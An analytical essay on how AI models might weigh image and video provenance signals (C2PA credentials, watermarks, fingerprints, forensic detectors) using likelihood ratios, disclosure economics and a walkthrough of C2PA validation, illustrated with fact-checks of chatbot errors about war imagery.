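# Should AI models weigh images and video by their provenance and forensic reliability?

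## The question, and the signals that tell where a picture came from

Provenance is information about where a file came from and how people changed it. Two technical fields supply it. Engineers at technology companies, camera makers and news organisations build systems that attach a record to a picture or video when someone makes it. Researchers in media forensics examine the finished file for traces left by a camera, an editing program or an image generator. Both groups designed their methods for human readers, mainly editors and investigators. Now people also ask multimodal models, general AI models that take images or video as well as text, whether a photograph is real and what it shows, and the model, or software built on it, acts on the answer. Nobody has settled how much weight a model should give to provenance and forensic evidence. Most files carry no usable record, and people can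 remove or fake the signals.

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a bombed hospital and asks whether it is real. The caption names a city and dates the strike to last night. The file has no metadata, the hidden fields where cameras and programs record details such as time, place and device.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a picture is "real" may want to know whether a camera captured it, whether anyone has altered it since, or whether it shows what the caption says. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three, but the answers differ for many pictures from the wars of the past few years.

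*Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, from the Australian news agency AAP, describes a video that social media users passed off as a fresh strike on Tel Aviv. The footage was genuine, but it showed Ashdod, another Israeli city, after a Hamas rocket attack in October 2023. The opposite mismatch, a fake image attached to a claim that may be true, appeared in March 2026 after an airstrike on a school in Iran. *Viral photo of funeral for girls killed in Israeli strike* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, concluded that a widely shared picture of the victims' funeral was AI-generated, partly because two of the photo frames in it were identical. That finding is not evidence that the funeral never took place.

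Even an accurate label on a video doesn't verify its caption. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, whose publisher was placed in administrative detention even though the post was labelled as AI-generated. Checking the video's origin would have correctly shown how it was made, but not whether a bridge had collapsed.

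Models already get each of these questions wrong separately. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes two errors that xAI's chatbot Grok made when people asked it about a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok said that genuine video of the fire showed Tel Aviv, which is a mistake about the caption. It also insisted that a genuine photograph of the same fire was AI-generated, which is a mistake about capture.

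From February 2026, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact tested this routinely. Before publishing each article, they put a neutrally worded question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models. They counted 39 major errors in five months, most of them about pictures or footage. The models accepted fakes far more often than they rejected real material. Several accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, while one Gemini model dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Because Full Fact reported a count of failures, the result doesn't give an error rate. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files themselves. OpenAI's objection has some force, because a model can't examine a file it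 never receives.

The question about alteration is difficult because "altered" covers a great deal. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentic media (captured by a camera or microphone), fully synthetic media (generated by AI) and mixed media (modified by AI), and they expect mixed media to become most of what people see. One of the clearest examples of mixed media so far is a photograph of an American pilot kneeling before a local man in Kuwait after parachuting from a jet. The news agency AFP, in an investigation carried by Dawn, reported that the picture contained a watermark from Google's AI tools and showed the pilot with four fingers on each hand. But a video showed the same scene, satellite imagery confirmed the place, and AFP found an earlier, blurry version that matched the photograph exactly. Someone had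 apparently used AI to sharpen a real picture.

Sharpening an image with AI can mislead viewers. In January 2026, an AI-enhanced frame from a real video of a shooting by federal agents in Minneapolis went viral. The man who was shot had been holding a phone, but some viewers saw a weapon in the enhanced version. So when AI has altered a file, the event it shows may still have happened as described, but the detail people are arguing about may be false.

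### Four kinds of signal

The richest signal is signed metadata. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are shown to users as Content Credentials. Each record, called a manifest, lists claims about how a file was made and edited. The company, device or program making those claims, called the signer, signs them with a cryptographic key, so later tampering breaks the signature. According to IPTC, the standards body for news media, a manifest can include the time and place of capture, which would help check the hospital caption. But the manifest is stored alongside the picture in the file, and a screenshot or a platform's re-encoding can leave it behind. The loss or deliberate removal of provenance signals is called stripping. Even when a manifest is intact, Young and colleagues write that validated provenance "is not proof that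 the content is true", and how far to believe it depends on how much one trusts the signer.

Older kinds of metadata are unsigned. Cameras write Exif fields and news agencies add captions and credits in IPTC fields, but anyone with free software can rewrite either. These fields are therefore weak evidence on a file of unknown history, and more reliable when a trustworthy source has kept the copy. For example, Grok said that a recent photograph of a family in Gaza had been taken in Yemen in 2016. The German broadcaster DW refuted this using the photograph's metadata and the copies held by agencies such as the Associated Press. That evidence was convincing mainly because the agencies had kept the file themselves.

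An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels themselves, which a matching decoder can read. The most widespread is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now also adds to its own images. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reports that SynthID has marked over 100 billion images and videos. A watermark holds far less data than a manifest, but according to OpenAI it can better survive changes such as screenshots. A positive reading shows that a participating AI tool helped make or edit the file, but not how much the tool contributed. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* describes finding SynthID in an aerial view of burning buildings. The mark could not show whether the image was wholly generated or an edited photograph. Full Fact settled the matter by checking satellite pictures and finding that the view matched no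 American base in the country. A negative reading is even weaker evidence, since many generators add no watermark that the decoder would recognise.

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a picture's appearance, without adding anything to the file, and looks up in a database of known files. The most useful fingerprints here tolerate small edits, so a cropped or recompressed copy still matches its original. If the hospital photograph matched one that an agency had published in 2016, the caption would be false whatever the pixels looked like. Journalists use reverse image search in a similar way, and PolitiFact and others have traced many "new" war pictures to old events with it. Different pictures can produce the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. Fingerprints also can't distinguish a photograph taken last night from a picture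 generated last night, because neither will match anything in the database.

Forensic detectors are programs that use only a picture's pixels to estimate whether it is synthetic or altered. Most are trained on large sets of real and generated images and return a score. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on signed metadata or watermarks, which exist only where a company chose to add them. But the score is a statistical guess, so a detector can flag a genuine picture or miss a fake one.

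One older forensic method identifies only which camera took a picture. Manufacturing leaves each pixel of an image sensor slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbours, which adds a faint, fixed pattern of noise to every frame. An examiner extracts the noise from a number of photographs by a known camera, averages it until the scenes cancel out and the fixed pattern remains, and measures how closely the noise in the disputed picture correlates with that pattern. A strong correlation ties the picture to that individual camera. Resizing and heavy compression weaken the pattern, however, and the examiner needs the camera or pictures that certainly came from it, which will rarely be available for a hospital photograph by a stranger.

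### What reaches the model

These signals are useful to a model only if they reach it, and often they do not. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to image input, states that its model Claude receives no metadata from images, so a photograph looks the same to Claude with or without a manifest. The guide adds that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, and tells developers not to rely on it for that. OpenAI likewise states that its models do not process file names or metadata.

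The model may not receive the original pixels either. Claude's software first shrinks large images, and on recent models it reduces a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, less than half as many pixels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps all but enormous images at full size by default, but its "low" setting shrinks images to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking can blur the fine traces that forensic methods look for. A watermark may survive, but the model still needs the matching decoder to read it.

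Provenance reaches a model by one of two routes. In the first, the surrounding software reads the signals and gives the model the result. Google's Gemini app works this way. Kohli and Richardson (2025) say in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the app checks for SynthID and then uses "its own reasoning" to compose the answer. In May 2026 Google began adding C2PA records to the check. Other developers can build the same thing with free code, such as the library Google released with *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026).

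The other route is a tool that the model calls itself. In 2025, Sam Patterson planted false GPS coordinates in the Exif fields of some photographs and told OpenAI's o3 to read the fields with a short program. According to the account Willison quotes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 noticed that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok while the scene looked Andean, and it discounted them. The model used the content of the photographs to check their metadata, but this is a single anecdote about a crude fake.

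Tools that check for these signals also have limits. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that software can call to check an image for C2PA records and SynthID, looking for signs of OpenAI's own generators. Suppose the hospital photograph came straight from a phone that signs its pictures. The service would return "not_detected" because the file has no C2PA record from OpenAI, and the actual signer would appear only in a separate field. A developer who passed on only the headline result would leave out the best evidence in the file. OpenAI warns that "not_detected" does not show that a human made the picture, or even rule out that OpenAI's models did.

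### Four policies for the model

A model could ignore provenance and judge only the content, such as the rubble, the shadows and the lettering on the ambulances. Any model that receives only pixels does this by default. This policy treats every file alike and doesn't penalise people for using old cameras, but generators keep removing the flaws it depends on. Even when a model finds a flaw, it can draw the wrong conclusion. A model that counted the Kuwaiti pilot's fingers, answered "AI" and stopped there would have misled its user about a real event.

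A model could instead trust signed media and doubt the rest. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, come closest to this by separating files with verifiable proof of how they were made from files without it. They do so for a good reason. If only AI images are labelled, people wrongly assume that everything unlabelled is authentic, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Lynch and Hanna do not say that viewers should disbelieve unsigned files, understandably, since these include the hospital photograph and nearly every other photograph ever taken. Whether the policy can work depends on how many genuine pictures arrive with their signatures intact and how hard it is for a liar to get a signature.

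A third policy is to weigh each signal by its measured reliability, as a doctor weighs a test result by how often the test is wrong. OpenAI takes a similar approach to its own service, advising that a detection be treated as evidence of one specific signal and combined with other evidence. This policy requires someone to have measured the error rates on files that went through the same apps and compression as the file in question. An adversary can also change those rates by stripping a signal or by forgery, which means giving a file a signal it should not carry.

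The model could instead set the file aside and check the claim against other sources. Thomas Nowotny, an AI researcher at the University of Sussex, told AFP in a story carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that people should put photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". Wu and colleagues want independent corroboration before any decision with serious consequences, though they would also inspect the file's origin. They warn that several pictures that agree are not independent, and prove little, if one person generated them all from the same reference images.

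Professional fact-checkers mostly work by corroboration, and models can use their findings. After Full Fact published its article on the aircraft window, every model that had accepted the picture corrected itself. Models have done worse before such an article exists, which is when a user would be asking about a hospital hit last night. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, tracked Grok's answers about a video said to show a bombed school in Minab, Iran. Within 24 hours Grok had said the video was from Pakistan and from Kabul, and later it told some users that the footage came from Minab after all.

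## Theory: how far a signal, or its absence, should change a belief

Weighing a signal by its reliability takes two numbers. For a watermark, one is how often it turns up on synthetic pictures, and the other is how often it turns up on real ones. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use when one writes the belief as odds. Someone who thinks a picture three times as likely to be real as fake holds odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. When evidence arrives, that person multiplies:

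odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. For example, a hypothetical detector might flag 80% of synthetic pictures and 10% of real ones. A flag then has a ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, so it multiplies the odds of "synthetic" by 8. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, so it cuts those odds to less than a quarter of what they were. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged.

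A likelihood ratio of 8 means that the odds that the picture is synthetic are eight times what they were before. Where fakes are rare, the picture may still be more likely to be real than synthetic. Concluding that it is eight times as likely to be synthetic as real is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, because prosecutors have told juries that if a match would rarely occur by chance, the defendant is equally unlikely to be innocent.

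### What forensic scientists report

Forensic scientists guard against the fallacy by dividing the work between the expert and the court. As *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out, the expert reports only the likelihood ratio. The judge or jury supplies the prior odds from everything else in the case, and should multiply the two. The court also decides how much certainty it needs. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), a paper on synthetic voices, derives that threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If dismissing a genuine recording is nine times as bad as accepting a fake one, the court should call a recording fake only when the odds that it is fake are at least 9 to 1.

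This division suits AI models. A tool that has examined the file can supply the ratio, and the model is better placed to supply the prior because it has the caption and the user's question. A detector that returns "92% likely to be AI" combines the two. Its percentage already includes an assumption about how common fakes are, usually inherited from the training data, and the model can't separate that assumption from the evidence in the picture.

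Getting a trustworthy ratio is harder than it looks from the formula. Van Houten, Alberink and Geradts (2012), in *Implementation of the Likelihood Ratio Framework for Camera Identification*, tried to get one from sensor noise, the fixed pattern that can tie a picture to an individual camera. They fitted one curve to the correlations between pictures and cameras that truly matched, and another to the correlations between those that didn't. The ratio for a disputed picture is found by taking the height of the matching curve at that picture's correlation and dividing it by the height of the non-matching curve at the same point.

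Van Houten and colleagues tested two kinds of camera, a phone and a better Sony model. For both, the likelihood ratio sometimes fell as the match got closer, when it should have risen. For the Sony, the ratios in favour of a match were also "absurdly high". The method separated matches from non-matches so well that no non-match had scored near the disputed picture, so the ratio's denominator came from the far tail of a fitted curve, where there were no data. Van Houten and colleagues note that any highly informative comparison, including fingerprints and glass, has this problem. Their alternative is to ask only whether the correlation passes a threshold, which gives smaller but more trustworthy ratios.

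A threshold ratio is easy to work out. It is the share of true matches that pass, divided by the share of non-matches that pass. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, give the necessary rates for the standard sensor-noise method:

| Pictures tested | Likelihood ratio implied by a match |
|---|---|
| About a million Flickr photographs, in the study that set the standard threshold | about 40,000 |
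| Normally exposed phone pictures | about 1,250 |
| Underexposed phone pictures | at most 185 |

Flickr users mostly upload their best pictures, so the Flickr study hardly tested dark ones. The rival hypothesis matters even more. Martin and colleagues cite a study of a Fujifilm X-T30 in which the method correctly rejected only 0.8% of pictures taken by other cameras of the same model. If the defence argues that somebody else's X-T30 took the picture, a match with the defendant's X-T30 is almost no evidence against that claim.

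Likelihood ratios built from a similarity score are also flawed because they don't reflect how rare the matching features are. *Source-anchored, trace-anchored, and general match score-based likelihood ratios* (Reinders, Guan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with getaway cars. Two red Ferraris are as similar as two black Toyota Corollas, but a witness who saw a red Ferrari narrows the police search far more than one who saw a black Corolla.

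Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, measured the error from ignoring typicality by simulating a population whose true likelihood ratios are known. One simulated suspect is exactly at the population average and another is some way above it. The true ratio is about 2.2 for a trace identical to the average suspect and about 3.3 for a trace identical to the unusual one. A score that records only the distance between trace and suspect is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Methods that used similarity alone performed poorly, while the better methods that also used typicality came reasonably close to the true ratios.

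The scores are also somewhat arbitrary, because an examiner can build the set of non-matches in several ways. Reinders and colleagues note that different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Scores that share a picture or a camera also depend on one another, and they write that nobody yet knows how to correct for this. Even so, all three versions they tried on 48 cameras rarely supported the wrong conclusion.

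The purer approach is to model the measurements directly, without using a score. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, does this for glass fragments, each described by the amounts of 18 elements. The new method cut the standard measure of error by a factor of 4.5 compared with earlier methods of the same kind, but an existing system that adjusts its output afterwards still does 1.5 times better. Since 18 numbers per fragment are this hard to model, a true likelihood ratio for the millions of pixels in a photograph is unlikely any time soon. In practice, a forensic detector's ratio will have to come from counting how often it flags known real and known synthetic files, and those files need to resemble the one in question.

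### When there is no credential

The photograph of the bombed hospital came from a stranger and has no manifest. To work out how much the missing manifest should change our belief that the photograph is real, suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of real pictures in circulation carry credentials and 0.1% of fakes do.

The probability of finding no credential is then 0.998 if the picture is real and 0.999 if it is fake. The likelihood ratio in favour of "real" is 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999. A model that initially gave the picture a 50% chance of being real should lower that to 49.97%.

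Finding a credential would have doubled the odds that the picture was real, raising the model's estimate from 50% to 67%. A missing credential changes the estimate far less because most files don't have one. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, explains that the belief one holds before looking is an average of the beliefs one might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. A large rise on the few files with credentials therefore balances a tiny fall on all the others. Even if 20% of real pictures and 10% of fakes carried credentials, a hundred times as many as before, a missing one would only lower the estimate from 50% to 47%.

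Suppose the photograph's caption credits a news agency that signs 95% of its output, and 90% of those signatures are still readable when the picture reaches the user (these figures are also illustrative). A picture that really came from the agency would have a readable signature 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90) and lack one 14.5% of the time. A picture from anywhere else would almost certainly lack the agency's signature, so the probability of finding none is about 1. The likelihood ratio for a missing signature is therefore about 0.145. A model that was 80% confident in the credit started with odds of 4 to 1. The missing signature lowers them to 0.58 to 1, a probability of about 37%.

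The same missing manifest was worth nothing in one case and overturned a fairly confident belief in the other. Most of the work in the agency calculation is done by the survival rate, which depends on how the copy travelled. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a signal's durability in just this way, as the probability that a verifier can still recover it after the transformations that files actually undergo on a given route. Changing only that number gives very different answers:

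| Illustrative route | Signatures that survive | No signature, if the picture is the agency's | Belief in the credit, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from the agency's own site | 99% | 6% | 19% |
| The case above | 90% | 14.5% | 37% |
| Reposted on platforms that often remove manifests | 50% | 52.5% | 68% |
| Mostly passed on as screenshots | 10% | 90.5% | 78% |

The 37% is the probability that the agency supplied the picture. This differs from the probability that the picture is real, because people also put false credits on genuine photographs.

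The absence of a signal counts as evidence only in proportion to how strongly one expected to find it. A model that receives no metadata, such as Claude, finds no credential on any file, signed or unsigned, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Such a model would be wrong to cite the missing credential as a reason for doubt.

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to the glacier researcher Dugald Bell. Yet Bell himself argued from missing evidence in 1897, when he claimed that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly anyone had found any. His argument was sound because such traces were to be expected. The philosopher Elliott Sober later argued in probabilistic terms that absence of evidence always counts for something,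 but that where nobody expected to find evidence, it counts for so little that ignoring it does no harm.

Brewer thinks this account is incomplete, because geologists also take weak absences seriously as a prompt to ask what could have destroyed the evidence. The same approach works well for pictures. A missing manifest on a stranger's photograph hardly justifies a lower probability, but it is a decent reason to ask where the user got the file and whether anyone has the original.

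A signal can be missing for several reasons. Jia and colleagues distinguish signals that were never issued, signals lost in circulation, and signals that are present but no longer valid. They argue that treating all three as "no credential" casts suspicion on innocent files and makes evasion easy. A negative watermark reading is just as ambiguous, and *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) says verifiers should be free to abstain, an option that a yes-or-no tool doesn't offer.

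### How forgery limits a valid credential

A valid credential is stronger evidence that a file is genuine when fewer fakes carry one. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of genuine files carry a valid credential and 1% of fakes do. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and a model that was 50% confident the file was genuine should become 98% confident. If 10% of fakes carry one, the ratio is 5 and the model's confidence should rise only to 83%.

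Getting more honest people to sign cannot fix this, because the ratio can never exceed one divided by the share of fakes that carry the credential. If that share is 10%, putting credentials on every genuine file would raise the ratio only from 5 to 10. A fake signed with a stolen key lowers the ratio as much as one signed by a careless signer, and unbreakable cryptography prevents only the forgeries that would require breaking it.

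An average forgery rate can also mislead. Most people who post fake pictures are joking or chasing clicks and won't bother to obtain a valid credential, but an intelligence service faking an atrocity might. If only 1% of all fakes carry a valid credential but 30% of the well-funded ones do, then a credential on a picture that could start a war has a likelihood ratio below 2, not the 50 implied by the published average. A model should use the rate among the kind of fakes it may be facing, and a separate rate for each signer, because some signers are much easier to fool than others.

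The rate of forged credentials will also change. A forged credential is worth little while viewers ignore credentials, and a great deal once models accept signed files and doubt the rest. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) includes a model of costly falsification, in which a sender can misrepresent the facts at a price. The same logic applies to pictures. People who gain from a fake will pay for a credential as long as the extra belief is worth more to them than the forgery costs. As more of them pay, the likelihood ratio falls until a forged credential is no longer worth buying. In the long run, the price of forgery therefore probably determines how much a credential should change a belief. Error rates measured before models began to rely on credentials would understate the errors afterwards. This argument is based on incentives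 rather than measured rates, and gives little indication of how fast the decline would be.

With marks that identify AI output, the incentives are the opposite. Someone passing off a synthetic picture as real wants the mark gone, so trusting the mark gives people more reason to remove it. A false mark is useful to someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture, which is called a reversal attack, but that person may not need one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence against them as AI-generated. A model that treats a missing credential as suspicious would make that excuse more convincing.

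### When silence is bad news

So far the missing credential has been an accident of technology, but sometimes a person chooses to leave it out. If signing were easy and viewers preferred signed pictures, someone with a real picture would have little reason to leave it unsigned. Economists have studied a similar choice by sellers. In *Good news and bad news*, Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman published a closely related result the same year.

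*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) turns the idea into a laboratory game. A computer gives the sender a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show the number or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess.

If every sender stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be 3, so a sender with a 5 does better to show it. Once senders with a 5 do so, the remaining numbers average 2.5, and a sender with a 4 should show it too. The same reasoning then applies to senders with a 3, and then to those with a 2. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain, so the receiver should take silence to mean 1. Economists call this process unravelling. If it applied to photographs, it would justify trusting signed media and doubting the rest, because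 everybody with a real picture would have signed it.

Over 45 rounds in which real players switched between the two roles at random, senders kept quiet more often than the theory predicts, and receivers guessed too high when they did. Telling receivers the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference. Telling them what share of senders had disclosed at each number improved their guesses, and senders then disclosed more. The equivalent for pictures would be a public record of how often each publisher signs them, which the agency calculation also requires.

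Players in the game were not suspicious enough of silence, but Jin and colleagues had deliberately removed the innocent reasons for it. A photograph can be unsigned for many innocent reasons, most obviously cost. A newspaper may need new cameras and software before it can sign anything, and a freelancer may reasonably decide that the extra trust isn't worth the money.

Most photographers have no credential to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product test sometimes gives no clear result. Buyers can't distinguish a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no clear result, so they can no longer treat silence as proof of low quality, which benefits sellers with bad results. Similarly, as long as most cameras cannot sign their images, a model that is fair to their owners will also give liars some protection, and I don't see how examining the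 file more closely would let it avoid that.

Signing may also be dangerous. Jia and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers can expose confidential activity and vulnerable users. Someone filming soldiers from a bedroom window has good reason not to attach a time, a place and a device to the video, and the more damning the footage, the stronger that reason. In such cases, the usual inference that an unsigned video is less likely to be authentic can be the opposite of the right one.

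In the laboratory, senders always chose whether to stay silent. A platform that removes manifests takes that choice away from honest and dishonest users alike, and a person who reposts a picture may never have had the manifest. The theory also assumes that senders can't lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If people can forge credentials, a dishonest sender can attach them to a fake instead of staying silent.

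Silence isn't always a bad sign, even when disclosure is simple. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied restaurants in Maricopa County that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it, apparently because not needing to boast made them look good. A famous news agency might likewise omit provenance data because it feels that its name is enough.

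Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly, a receiver with better outside information can end up worse off, because senders may reveal less. Better forensic detectors might therefore lead some honest photographers to stop signing their images.

Missing evidence is most informative when someone has asked for it directly. If a contributor tells a newspaper that they took a picture this morning on a phone that signs its photographs, the editor can ask for the original file. If the claim is true, the contributor should have the file and can easily send it without using a platform that might remove the signature. A refusal is therefore evidence against the claim, unless the contributor has a safety reason for withholding the file. A model can also ask its user for the original, and the reply will often be more useful than anything the model could infer from the copy it was given.

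### Signals that share a cause

When a file offers several signals, their ratios can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent among real pictures and also among synthetic ones. Otherwise, the second ratio has to be calculated using only files that show the first signal.

Suppose two detectors each perform like the invented one, flagging 80% of synthetic pictures and 10% of real ones, and both flag a picture that was 10% likely to be synthetic. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two flags have a combined ratio of 8 × 8, or 64, and the probability rises to 88%. If the detectors are identical, the second flag adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 8 and the probability rises only to 47%. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. For example, if the second detector flags 90% of the synthetic pictures that the first has flagged and 50% of the real ones, its flag has a ratio of only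 1.8, and the two flags together raise the probability to 62%. A model that treated these detectors as independent would report 88%, which is badly overconfident.

Jia and colleagues give two common cases of shared weakness: detectors trained on the same data, and records issued through the same authority. They recommend grouping signals that share a training source, an issuer or a vulnerability, and assessing each group as a whole. Simply counting the signals that agree is unreliable, because several could come from one compromised issuer.

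A manifest and an invisible watermark are often less independent than they look. Young and colleagues reserve high confidence for a watermark that points to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, because a watermark alone can't establish that the file is an exact copy of the one originally watermarked. The watermark can help find a manifest that someone has stripped, but both signals then depend on the same signer's honesty, so the watermark adds little evidence that the manifest's claims are true.

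Missing signals can share a cause. A single screenshot can remove an image's provenance manifest and Exif fields and blur the traces a forensic detector needs. A model that treated these as separate grounds for suspicion would count the same screenshot several times.

Scots criminal law applies the same principle in practice. As *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* notes, it requires evidence from a second independent source for any crucial fact. A good second source for a picture is one that could not be wrong for the same reason as the picture, such as a satellite image or a witness who has never seen the file.

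### From an authentic file to a true claim

Even a perfect reading of the file would not answer the user's real question. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, and criticises advocates who have implied that it does. Jia and colleagues describe a newsroom that has verified which device captured a video but has not established whether the caption is accurate, and they say the editors should record these as separate findings.

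Strong evidence that a photograph is genuine can add little support for its caption. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of captions like the hospital one are true when a camera took the picture, and 40% are true when the picture is fake, since people also make fake pictures of real events. A model that is 80% sure the photograph is genuine should then be 64% sure the caption is true. If excellent forensic work raises its confidence in the photograph to 99%, its confidence in the caption should rise only to about 70%, which is also the most that complete certainty about the photograph could support.

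If hospital staff are ten times as likely to report a strike when one happened as when it didn't, a phone call in which they confirm it would take the model from 64% to 95% with no further work on the picture. This is the best argument for verifying the claim instead of the image. The same approach works for ordinary paperwork. Wu and colleagues suggest that an accountant who receives a screenshot of a payment should check the ledger, and that a lawyer should compare an image of a contract with the executed document. By checking the ledger, the accountant would also catch a payment that later failed, which a forensic detector would miss because the screenshot is authentic.

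The argument is weaker when there is nothing else to check. In the first hours after a strike, a photograph may be the earliest evidence anyone has, and several news reports may all rest on it. The argument is also weaker when the question is about the file itself, as when a court has to decide whether someone fabricated an exhibit.

Provenance can also help with the caption if the manifest contains a time and place of capture, since those details would rule out old footage from another city. If they raised the share of true captions among genuine pictures from 70% to 95%, a model that gave the photograph a 99% chance of being genuine could give the hospital caption a 94% chance of being true, about the same as after the phone call. This assumes that the signer recorded the time and place correctly and that nobody fed the camera a false location.

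## Security analysis: what a valid signed record proves

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) defines what software can check about a manifest. Those checks are much narrower than confirming that the signer recorded the time and place correctly, which nobody can do by reading the manifest.

### How a camera or program writes the record

Imagine the hospital photograph came from a phone that supports C2PA. When the photographer takes the picture, the phone's software collects statements about it, which C2PA calls assertions. One names the action that produced the file. Others can give the time, the location, camera details and a thumbnail. The action can also carry a digital source type, a code from an IPTC list that distinguishes between camera captures, wholly AI-generated pictures and composites with AI-generated parts.

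The software then computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It adds this hash, called the hard binding, to the manifest as another assertion. It lists all the assertions in a document called the claim and signs the claim with a private key. It also attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to this signer. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to browsers. C2PA (2025) explains in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* that it deliberately chose existing, well-tested standards over new ones.

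The signer vouches for some assertions more than others. C2PA separates assertions the signer made from those the software only gathered while building the record, which might include text typed by a user.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program writes a new manifest for the new file, with its own assertions, hash and signature. It also keeps the phone's manifest as the record of an "ingredient". This is C2PA's word for a file used to make another. Before adding an ingredient, the program must validate it and record the result. The published file contains a chain of manifests, one for each step.

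Older links in this chain are weaker than the newest one. A validator can still check the phone's signature, but it can't check the phone's hash against the uncropped file, because that file is gone. It must rely on the editing program having made that comparison earlier. A chain also doesn't have to start at a camera. If an ingredient had no manifest, the validator reports "unknown provenance", which C2PA doesn't count as a failure. So a valid manifest from an editing program may show only that somebody opened a picture from an unknown source and cropped it.

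### How a validator checks it

A validator first finds the manifest, which is usually inside the file, though the file may instead contain a link to a copy online. The validator follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it, and if necessary to whoever certified that authority, until it reaches a name on its trust list. It checks the signature against the claim, and each assertion against the hash that the claim gives for it. It also checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing and, ideally, that the issuer hasn't revoked it. It then hashes the picture file and compares the result with the hard binding.

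C2PA gives the signed record, or manifest, one of three grades. A "well-formed" manifest follows the rules of the format. A "valid" one also has an intact signature, made while the signer's certificate was in force, and the validator has found no revocation. A "trusted" one is valid and has a certificate that leads back to the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate, so without the trust list a signature is no evidence of who signed.

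The specification is not entirely consistent about whether a valid record needs a trusted signer. Its definition of "valid" leaves out the trust list, but its validation procedure requires validators to reject a claim whose certificate does not trace back to a trusted authority. Two tools could therefore reasonably describe the same homemade record differently. They could also use different trust lists, because every validator must include C2PA's own list but may add others, and users may keep a private address book of signers they trust.

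Failures have several causes, and few of them are good evidence of a fake:

| What the validator finds | Possible causes | What a model should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest | Nobody made one, or the file lost it on the way | Very little, unless the supposed source signs routinely |
| A link to a manifest that it can't retrieve | The validator is offline, or the host has removed the record | Nothing yet |
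| The file doesn't match the hash | Someone edited or re-encoded the file, or the validator found the wrong manifest | The record doesn't cover this copy, so look for the original |
| The claim doesn't match the signature, or an assertion doesn't match the claim | Someone changed the record, or an error corrupted it | Ignore the record's contents and consider tampering |
| The certificate leads to no trusted authority | A homemade certificate, or an honest signer outside the list | The signer's name is unproven |
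| The signature dates from outside the certificate's lifetime | A signer went on using an expired certificate, or someone misused an old key | The record can't be relied on without other evidence |
| The issuer has revoked the certificate | Someone stole the key, or the product had a flaw | Treat the picture as unsigned |

C2PA acknowledges that a validator can't tell whether a mismatched hash comes from a changed file or the wrong manifest. A careful forger would have little reason to leave a broken record in a file, since it is easy to remove. So broken records probably come mostly from ordinary software that changed the picture without updating the manifest.

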